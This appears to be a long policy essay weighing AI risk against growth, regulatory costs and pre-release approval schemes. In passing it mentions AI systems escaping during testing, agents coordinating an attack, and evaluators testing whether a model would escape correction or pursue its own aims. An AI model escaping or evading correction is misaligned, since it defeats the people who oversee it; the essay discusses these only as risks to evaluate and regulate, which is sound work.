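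Faster growth makes AI more attractive, but it can increase the possible loss even more, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Suppose that damage exceeds the new technology's output by 2 in the first year. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the present value of this loss is 143 if the technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, but 1,000 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Fast growth also strengthens the case for waiting, because most of the benefits lie far in the future and a delay of a few years loses only a small part of them. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the best policy takes about 40 years to bring AI into every sector at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one.

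The difference is this large partly because 3.8 percent is close to the discount rate. At a discount rate of 6 percent, the two losses would be 59 and 91, and faster growth would matter much less. The model also works only if growth is below the discount rate, which excludes Jones's 10 percent unless people care very little about the future. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses, and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

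The growth rates come from a forecast that AI and other automation would add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to American growth. If AI adds only 0.6 points, the highest acceptable extinction risk under Jones's formula with γ = 2 is just 1 percent.

The model also assumes that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses AI. This may make waiting look better than it is. OpenAI learned from running its agents how they could coordinate an attack, and a country that kept AI out of its economy might learn much less. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest studying whether trying AI in a few sectors first would help.

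Companies adopt AI too early in this model because they bear only part of the harm. The government could correct this with a tax on each sector equal to the expected harm to everyone else. A single tax rate for all sectors may not work, because it can't change the order in which they adopt AI. AI-generated disinformation might be profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy, so social media might be the first sector to adopt AI when it should be the last. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a ban on AI in the most dangerous sectors until it has proved relatively safe elsewhere. Such a ban would do little about an AI system that escapes during testing.

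### What delay costs

The strongest argument against delay is that people will die waiting for AI that could have saved them. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that AI far more capable than humans could cure most of what kills them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will die without risky surgery.

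Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, but would live about 1,400 years if AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Measured by life expectancy, launching is better if the risk that it kills everyone is below p* = 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

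The 97 percent figure applies only if the alternative is never developing superintelligence. Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk each year. The table shows some of his results, calculated without discounting.

| How much the risk falls each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
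| By 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| By 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| By 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years |

For example, if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points, to 18 percent. But each person also has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year, and so of missing a launch that had an 80 percent chance of going well. That is a loss of about 2 percentage points (2.5 percent of 80 percent), which cancels the gain. This is why the best wait is only a few months.

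Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built the system, when they can study it directly. He therefore often favors moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full release. Amodei, by contrast, thinks a slowdown would be useful now.

Waiting can also prolong other dangers. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that many models assume technological stagnation is perfectly safe. If risky technologies already exist, faster progress may bring protective technologies sooner and make societies rich enough to pay for more safety. Suppose engineered viruses have a 0.2 percent chance each year of ending civilization until someone invents a reliable defense. If that takes 50 years, the total risk is about 10 percent, and halving the time roughly halves the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that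 the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high. This finding supports faster progress in general more than faster AI, since governments could speed up vaccines while slowing the most dangerous models.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom leaves out people who don't exist yet, and the online version emphasizes that a final judgment would need to include other factors. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong page expects people to use it to support acceleration anyway, although it assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems". In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent". At 58, Haggstrom should gain more than most people from faster medical progress, but is more worried about dying in an AI catastrophe before 65.

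The benefits also differ between people. By Bostrom's reasoning, people who are old, sick or poor should want AI sooner than those who are young, healthy and comfortable. A government that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore launch it sooner. But a dying person might still prefer a later launch for the sake of a grandchild.

### Which assumptions decide the answer

People who use the same model can disagree because they expect different risks. Jones mentions a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With γ = 2, both estimates are above the 4.9 percent he would accept for growth alone but far below the 29 percent he would accept if AI also halved the death rate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a figure of 75 percent for AI development at full speed. As Narayanan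 and Kapoor argue, none of these estimates has a solid basis.

The models differ less on whether a short delay is worthwhile than on whether to accept AI at all. Suppose AI would carry a 3 percent risk of extinction without a delay. In Jones's second model, with γ = 2, a one-year delay would leave people about 8 percent poorer in every later year. But they would still be getting rich, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by as little as 0.14 percentage points. If AI also halves the death rate, the required reduction is about 0.6 points. In Bostrom's model it is 2.4 points, because people who die during the year lose many centuries of life.

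A great deal depends on how much a year of delay reduces the risk of catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this using the AI Futures Project's guesses. In the model, AI developed at full speed goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The risk falls to about 8 percent if a developer spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then resumes development at the original pace and puts all its spare computing power into safety.

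This leaves customers without the developer's services for two and a half years. They lose all the value they would have received in the first two years, and 13 percent of the value over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan's main case assumes, another version needs only seven and a half months of safety research at the start and reduces the five-year value by 4.1 percent.

Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the AI Futures Project's guess that a regulated slowdown would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as this guess implies, no policy can keep the monthly danger below Gan's limit without delaying AI by more than a year. If research achieves nothing, waiting only adds to the danger from existing models. Houlden's *"The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk"* (2024) adds the option of pausing to Jones's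 model. In August 2025, Houlden corrected an error in the calculations and found that a pause is the best choice under some assumptions.

Discounting usually favors caution in these models, because it shrinks the value of long lives in the distant future. In Bostrom's comparison of building AI now with never building it, a discount rate of 3 percent lowers the largest risk worth taking from 97 percent to about 44 percent. But discounting can also favor haste if AI would make life much better immediately, because impatient people will want that improvement sooner.

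Giving more weight to future people can also justify either more or less caution. If Jones's spending model counts future generations as equal in number to people alive today, optimal spending rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, however, if AI brings unlimited consumption and halves the death rate, putting more weight on the future raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because future generations would also live longer.

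The 91 percent figure again comes from comparing accepting AI with never having it. Someone born in 2300 would lose a lot if humanity gave up AI forever, very little if it arrived a year later, and everything if AI killed everyone first. Counting future people therefore strengthens the case for a delay that reduces the risk, and Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile on that basis.

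## What regulation costs in innovation, competition and mistakes

In the previous section's models, the drawback of caution is delay. Regulation can also cost companies money, keep new companies out of the market and make officials' mistakes binding on everyone. Economists have measured these effects in nuclear power, phone apps, drugs and airlines. Frontier AI differs from all of them because a handful of companies spend billions of dollars a year on it. How well the evidence applies to AI therefore depends on what causes each effect.

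### Nuclear power and the cost of compliance

To comply with a rule, a company pays lawyers to interpret it, engineers to change the product and other staff to document the changes. If the rule changes halfway through a project, the company also has to redo finished work while still paying wages and interest.

American nuclear power is the standard example. Plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200 months. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, an essay also published by the think tank AEI, recounts that official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. The changes often applied to plants already under construction, and builders sometimes had to tear out completed work. In the essay's chart of 91 American and 66 French reactors, costs reached nearly $11,000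 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars for American plants under construction during the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, while French costs rose more modestly.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to regulation. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, broke the costs down by component. According to Pielke, they traced 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering. Both new rules and bad management raise indirect costs. Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that the cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. France regulated its reactors too, but a single state-owned utility built them to a few standard designs.

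If a new rule banned some of the data used to train a finished AI model, its developer might have to repeat months of training. A new test for finished models would cost much less. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that clear rules can speed companies up, because uncertainty about liability paralyzes them. The nuclear record supports the claim about uncertainty, but a clear and stable rule can still be expensive.

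### Europe's privacy law and the missing newcomers

Compliance costs that don't depend on a company's size fall hardest on small companies. A $5 million cost is 25 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 million, but 0.025 percent for one that takes in $20 billion. Such costs cause some small companies to close and keep others from starting. When nobody can predict which products will succeed, the products lost this way include some that would have succeeded.

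The best-studied case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect on May 25, 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, model a developer who launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds the cost of building it. An app that is expected to earn $60,000 and costs $50,000 to build has an expected profit of $10,000. If the law adds $8,000 to the cost and reduces revenue by $5,000, that profit becomes a $3,000 loss, and the developer doesn't build the app. A developer who has already built an app withdraws it only if its remaining revenue doesn't justify the cost of compliance.

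Janßen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the apps disappeared when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much, so the missing apps included successful ones. The researchers estimate that, in the long run, users lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

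The study's weakness is that it compares the same store before and after the law. The GDPR covers anyone who handles Europeans' data, so there were hardly any unaffected apps to compare against. Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google caused most of the drop. In December 2017 it announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and in 2018 it purged outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. The store lost 116,654 apps in one day in March, weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no similar drop.

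A survey of 650 German developers in the original paper suggests that the law had some effect. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so it may understate the damage.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman made a better comparison by subtracting the change in US venture capital deals from the change in EU deals, which removes swings that affect both places. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that monthly EU deals fell by 26.1 percent relative to American ones. The fall was about 31 percent for companies that relied more on data and 30.3 percent for those up to three years old. One would expect this pattern if the GDPR was the cause.

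Their data end in April 2019, less than a year after the law took effect, and the decline was largest in the first six months. The method also exaggerates the loss if investors moved money from Europe to America, because each moved deal lowers the European total and raises the American total it is compared with. But a comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results. A follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6 percent, while a 13 percent fall in deals by European investors was not statistically significant. Distant investors probably found it harder to judge whether a startup complied, so some of the damage may have come from uncertainty about the law rather than its requirements.

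### Drug approval and the mistakes nobody sees

An official who approves a dangerous product may have to answer to its victims, but if the official blocks a good one, the people it would have helped usually never find out. Companies also know their products better than officials do, so a cautious official will keep asking for more evidence, sometimes long after waiting has begun to do more harm than good.

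The most famous attempt to measure this concerns a 1962 American drug law. Thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in Europe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had kept it off the American market under the existing law, which required proof that a drug was safe. The 1962 law also required proof that a drug worked, and removed a 180-day limit on the FDA's decision.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that new drugs fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 law, Peltzman fitted an equation to 15 years of earlier data on prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than companies introduced. The United States also fell behind Britain, introducing 1.13 times as many new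 drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only about half as many in 1966–71. Peltzman concluded that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and estimated that the net cost was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drugs.

Critics reply that the easy discoveries may have been running out. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, and drug research became less productive in Britain too. Peltzman's equation attributes the earlier fall to market conditions, but 15 data points are a weak basis for an eight-year forecast. He also inferred the value of drugs from what doctors prescribed, although Congress had acted because it thought advertising misled doctors. He reached the same conclusion when he used experts' ratings instead.

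The 1973 paper's biggest limitation as evidence about AI is that it doesn't count the law's effects on safety, which Peltzman covered in a longer study. The main reason to require approval for frontier models is to prevent rare disasters, and a study that leaves out thalidomide can't show whether such a policy does more good than harm.

*Peltzman Revisited* uses more recent evidence. After the government eased barriers to generic drugs in 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. Accelerating the approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had very large net benefits. The vaccines still went through trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, so regulators can sometimes save a lot of time without skipping trials.

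The speed of regulatory review matters more for AI than for drugs. A drug patent lasts 20 years, while rivals may overtake a frontier model in six months, so a two-month review could use up a third of its time as a leading product. Officials also have less evidence for judging a model than for judging a drug. Researchers can count how many patients recover in a drug trial, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a model would pursue its own aims once it had the chance.

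### What compliance would cost a frontier company

California's disclosure law, SB 53, places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Suppose one of them needs 50 full-time employees to comply, at $1 million each per year, a high estimate for writing safety plans and incident reports. According to The Information, OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. At that rate, the $50 million annual cost of compliance would add about 0.4 percent to its research and development budget. The real increase is probably smaller, since leading developers already published safety plans before the law passed.

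Official cost estimates for the EU's AI Act are also small by this standard. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that a typical high-risk AI system, such as a program that screens job applicants, would cost about €170,000 to supply. Complying with the law would add €6,000 to €7,000, and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500. A company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to run it. For a startup with €2 million in annual revenue, €330,000 is 16.5 percent of that revenue, while OpenAI spends the same amount on research in less than 15 minutes.

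The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors light regulation, calculated in 2021 that the EU's AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's supporting study replied that this misused their figures. Their highest estimate of the extra cost applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that were not already taking any of the required precautions. Both sets of estimates were based on an early draft that did not include rules for general-purpose models.

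The GDPR gives a better idea of what large companies end up paying. *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford, 2024) cites a report that the 500 largest American companies spent about $7.8 billion preparing for the law, or $16 million each, which a frontier AI company could easily afford.

Delay could cost far more than paperwork. If a new model would bring in an extra $500 million a month, a two-month wait for approval would cost $1 billion, 20 times the $50 million in the SB 53 example. A disclosure law avoids most of this cost because companies don't have to wait for permission.

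The evidence on apps and startups is a poor guide to a law that covers only the largest developers, because the price of chips already keeps almost everyone else out. But a law aimed at large companies can still discourage smaller ones from growing. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied France, where many labor rules apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. They found that companies just below the limit were less likely to innovate, and estimated that the rules reduced innovation in the whole economy by about 5 percent. An AI company probably wouldn't give up billions of dollars to stay below a revenue threshold, but it might train a slightly smaller model to stay below a compute threshold, especially if crossing it meant waiting for approval.

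Regulation could also hurt startups indirectly. Many build their products on open-weight models, which developers might stop releasing if they feared liability or a long review.

### Fifty sets of rules

Companies complain less about any one state law than about having to follow many. All 50 states considered AI bills in 2025, and 38 adopted about 100 measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. If each state required its own annual safety report at a cost of $100,000, a company operating in all 50 would pay $5 million a year, mostly to repeat the same information in different formats. If the states accepted one another's reports, it would pay $100,000. Conflicting requirements are worse than repetitive ones, because a company can't satisfy both by following the stricter law. A large state can also end up setting policy for people in other states, who didn't elect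 its legislators, because developers rarely build a separate model for each state.

State laws on frontier models have so far conflicted only modestly. New York's governor signed the state's frontier AI law in December 2025 after having it rewritten to follow California's closely. Most other state measures deal with particular uses of AI, such as hiring, insurance or fake images of real people. State laws also let legislators learn from one another's mistakes, which is useful when nobody knows which rules work.

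The companies' preferred remedy is federal preemption, in which Congress overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Abiri recounts that supporters warned the country would otherwise lose the AI race to China. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment removing the moratorium from the bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, proposed the amendment. Her state has a law protecting musicians from AI imitations. Bradford notes that in 2012 Blackburn had warned Congress that European-style privacy rules make "innovation stall".

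An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defense bill failed late in 2025. On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. In the order he also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the states' rules stayed in force unless a court blocked them. The bipartisan draft of 2026 is narrower than the House's moratorium because it would suspend only some state laws.

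A single national standard would answer the complaint about fifty sets of rules. The 2025 moratorium would have removed many state rules without replacing them with federal ones, which helps explain why even some opponents of heavy regulation voted against it. Critics who mainly object to differences between state rules should be willing to accept a federal law as strict as California's, and if they aren't, their objection is to regulation itself.

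### Whether AI companies want rules to protect themselves

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the firms it should restrain. The economist George Stigler explained why in 1971. A rule that keeps out competitors can be worth a lot of money to a few companies, so they lobby hard for it, while each customer loses too little to bother fighting it. Officials also rely on the companies for information and may hope to work for them later.

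The effects of regulation on American airlines are well measured. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled service, and it approved none. The board had no control over flights within California. In 1965 the legal scholar Michael Levine pointed out that the cheapest ticket from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost $11.43, while the cheapest from Boston to Washington, a trip only 59 miles longer, cost $24.65. Congress began to dismantle the system in 1978. Unlike the board, officials under a disclosure law such as SB 53 control neither entry nor prices, but an agency that had to approve every frontier model would control entry.

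In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) takes a similar view of AI companies' calls for a slowdown, and suggests that a race costing billions may not make the best sales pitch.

Some of the companies' conduct supports the charge. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful models, when OpenAI was in the lead and a license would have been an obstacle for competitors trying to catch up. Time then reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied the EU in 2022 to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category. OpenAI looks self-interested because it asked for rules in general but resisted the ones that were about to bind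 it.

But most of the lobbying has opposed regulation. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others put more than $100 million behind a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Abiri notes that OpenAI and Google both stressed international competition in their 2025 advice to the White House, and that OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". If regulation reliably protected the leading companies, more of them would be funding campaigns for it.

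Anthropic's record is mixed. It endorsed SB 53, whose main burdens fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals, so the law is poorly suited to holding back startups. But Anthropic also supports export controls that deny chips to its Chinese competitors. In June 2026 the government used those same controls to take Anthropic's own best models offline, so a company that asks for a stronger regulator can't count on favorable treatment.

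In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that both Baptists and bootleggers supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. Safety campaigners and a market leader could support AI licensing in the same way. Supporters' motives don't settle whether a rule is good, so it is more useful to ask how much discretion the rule gives officials. A published threshold that applies to everyone leaves officials little room for favors. They have much more when they decide case by case, as the government did when it vetted OpenAI's first customers for GPT-5.6, and companies then have a strong reason to stay on good terms with them.

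### Whether regulation explains Europe's lag

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that strict digital regulation had made the EU "late to the race", according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). Europe does lag, with no equivalent of Google or OpenAI, and Bradford reports that American companies invest six times as much in AI as European ones.

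Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, replies that strict rules came too late to explain Europe's failure to produce its own internet giants. Google began in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, when Europe regulated the internet lightly. A European law of 2000 shielded websites from liability for their users' posts much as American law did, and the EU opened its first antitrust investigation of Google only in 2010.

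Bradford blames four factors other than regulation. Europe has 24 official languages and many conflicting national laws, so a startup can't expand across it as easily as across the United States. Its capital markets are small and fragmented, its bankruptcy laws punish failure, and its immigration policies attract less foreign talent.

The timing argument shows that regulation didn't start the gap, but later rules could still have widened it. Bradford accepts that the GDPR put a real burden on small companies. Jia and colleagues cite yearly venture investment of 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 percent in the United States. As a rough estimate, if the GDPR had cut European investment by 26 percent and repealing it restored all of that, Europe's share would rise to about 0.27 percent. That would be a valuable gain, but it would close only about a seventh of the investment gap with the United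 States.

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, arrived at an even lower estimate, attributing roughly 2 percent of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States to the strictness of regulation. Among 4.7 million European patent applications, they found no absolute decline after the GDPR, the EU's climate program or the AI Act. In privacy technology, Europe's total fell relative to other countries, but the number of high-quality patents rose.

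Patents are a weak measure of innovation in frontier AI, however, because companies keep many of their best training methods secret. The AI Act is also too recent for a fair test, since it became law in 2024 and some of its main duties do not yet apply. In climate technology and AI, the EU combined its rules with large subsidies, so the effect of the rules alone is hard to see.

The EU now acts as though Vance had a point. Its rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament approved a delay in June (Perugini, *Europe's regulatory double bind*). The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America* cites Bradford to argue that the delay answers the wrong question. Critics of the AI Act aren't satisfied either, and a commentator in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes "more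 cosmetic than real". The delay spares companies some costs for now, but they still have to guess what the rules will be when they apply.

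## Requiring tests and approval before release

Disclosure laws such as SB 53 put little burden on frontier companies, partly because the companies don't have to wait for permission. Under an approval regime, a company cannot release a model until outsiders have tested it and the government has had a chance to object. Such a law has to specify which developers or models it covers, who tests the models and for what, what result blocks a release, and who hears appeals.

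Amodei answered most of these questions in June 2026 with a proposal modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Until recently he wanted much less regulation. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law could have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers, and Anthropic supported disclosure instead. He now thinks the dangers are definite enough to test for. He expects to want stricter rules if models come to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, but he thinks it is too early to write them.

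### Covering models or covering companies

Amodei's proposal would cover every model above a compute threshold. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. A developer can work out before training whether a model will cross such a threshold. But training compute is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from autumn 2024 that beat many frontier models at math and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

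The amount of compute used to train a model is also hard to define. Developers use some models to write training material for others, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the compute used for that writing, and how to count training runs that crash and restart. If states decided differently, a model could qualify as a frontier model in one state but not in another, and companies would have a reason to choose accounting methods that kept them below the threshold.

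Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute. They expect only five to ten American firms to be involved in frontier development. Banking and insurance regulators already supervise whole firms, because financial products change too quickly for officials to regulate one at a time. A regulator that supervises a whole company can also examine risks that don't come from any particular model, such as an employee who could sabotage the company's safety systems.

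The table compares a threshold of 10^26 operations with a threshold of $1 billion in annual research spending.

| Model | Above the compute threshold? | Developer above the spending threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| A large company's biggest model | Yes | Yes |
| A large company's small but capable model | No | Yes |
| A university's model, once 10^26 operations are cheap | Yes | No |
| A startup's cheap but dangerous model | No | No |

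A spending threshold works better as long as dangerous abilities first appear at companies that spend billions, but it fails once a small firm can reproduce those abilities cheaply. Such a threshold suits inspections and disclosure better than approval, because an approval law still has to specify which of a company's models need permission, and no agency could review every weekly update.

### Who does the testing

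Amodei's four test areas call for different methods. For biological weapons, researchers can run an uplift trial, in which one group of novices plans laboratory work with the model's help and another does so without it. For hacking, they can ask the model to break into a practice network, and for automated research, they can give it research problems. Loss of control is the hardest to test, because evaluators have to infer from staged situations what a model would do if it had a real chance to escape correction.

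A government agency could run the tests itself. Amodei would also accept "regulatory markets", an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government sets the result it wants, for example that a model must not give novices serious help with a pathogen, and then licenses competing private evaluators. This is similar to Ball's certification scheme, except that every developer has to hire an evaluator.

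Private evaluators can pay higher salaries than a government agency and change their tests faster. But the developer chooses and pays the evaluator. European medical device makers have long hired private certifiers, which governments supervise. Under this system, the French company PIP kept its certificate for years while filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Its certifier announced visits in advance, so PIP could hide the material. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

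In aviation, the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on their own aircraft because they know the designs best. Boeing's staff did this for the 737 MAX, and FAA officials did not fully understand new flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down. The software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Frontier AI companies have an even greater advantage in expertise over the government, so an AI regulator would need engineers who could challenge the companies' claims.

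### What result blocks a release

Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a model that presents "unacceptable risks". The FAA can set a much more precise standard for airliners. It requires any failure that would destroy the plane to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate that rate from the failure rates of the parts. Nobody can calculate such a figure for an AI model, so officials would have to choose a passing score on tests that only roughly measure the danger.

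Suppose one in 20 frontier models is dangerous, and a test flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. Of 200 models, 10 are dangerous, and the test flags 8 of them, along with 19 of the 190 safe models. So 19 of the 27 flagged models, or 70 percent, are safe. Raising the passing score might catch one of the two dangerous models the test missed, but it would also block more safe ones.

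The appeal process matters a great deal when so many refusals are mistaken. Amodei asks for protection against arbitrary decisions but does not name anyone to hear appeals. When the FAA revokes a certificate, the holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, and then to a federal court. An emergency order takes effect at once, and the board must rule on the appeal within 60 days. A similar deadline would suit AI because frontier models lose their lead quickly. Judges could decide whether the agency followed its own criteria, though not whether a model is safe.

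The standard for blocking a model can also be too high. In the fall of 2026, a draft bill by Anthropic leaked. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the bill would make it enormously hard for the government to block a model, while overriding parts of state law. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the draft better.

### What existing laws require

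No law in the United States or the European Union makes developers of general-purpose models obtain approval before release. California's SB 1047, which would have come closest, required developers to have safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. It also prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

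California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report with each new frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their tests for catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking their safety frameworks, but they write those frameworks themselves.

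New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's revisions removed that ban. The remaining duties resemble California's, but the deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Amodei lists Illinois's SB 315 as another disclosure law that Anthropic supported.

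The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. Every developer must document its models, give technical information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations (a tenth of California's threshold). The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

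Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Amodei wants the United States to have the power to reverse a release. The EU already has that power, though it has little effect on open-weight models.

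### How a voluntary program became something like licensing

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm Paul Weiss noted that the classified tests that determine which models qualify may never become public. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* adds that the decision is not purely technical, because the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, has a role in it.

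The order explicitly does not impose mandatory licensing. A commentator at Just Security argued that the president could not have imposed it without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. Another commentator there thought the order still laid the groundwork for mandatory review, because it created a government test for when a model's hacking capabilities become dangerous.

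Ten days later the Commerce Department got around the obstacle with export controls. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action against Anthropic as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. A company with millions of users can't easily tell which of them are foreign, which probably explains why Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for everyone. Both returned on July 1.

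Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the usual court review of whether an agency acted reasonably, so Anthropic could not have asked a judge to weigh the evidence that the models were dangerous. It could still have argued in court that the department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers.

RANE (2026) reported that Altman called the limits the government requested on GPT-5.6's release "bad news", and that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". According to Axios, the administration approved a broad release on July 8.

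Critics who call this de facto licensing include Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. Conner had made the case in August for the Center for American Progress. Conner argues that no single step created a licensing system, but the administration now sets the standards and decides who gets early access and when companies may release their models. Conner also argues that after what happened to Anthropic, other companies would see an implicit threat behind any request.

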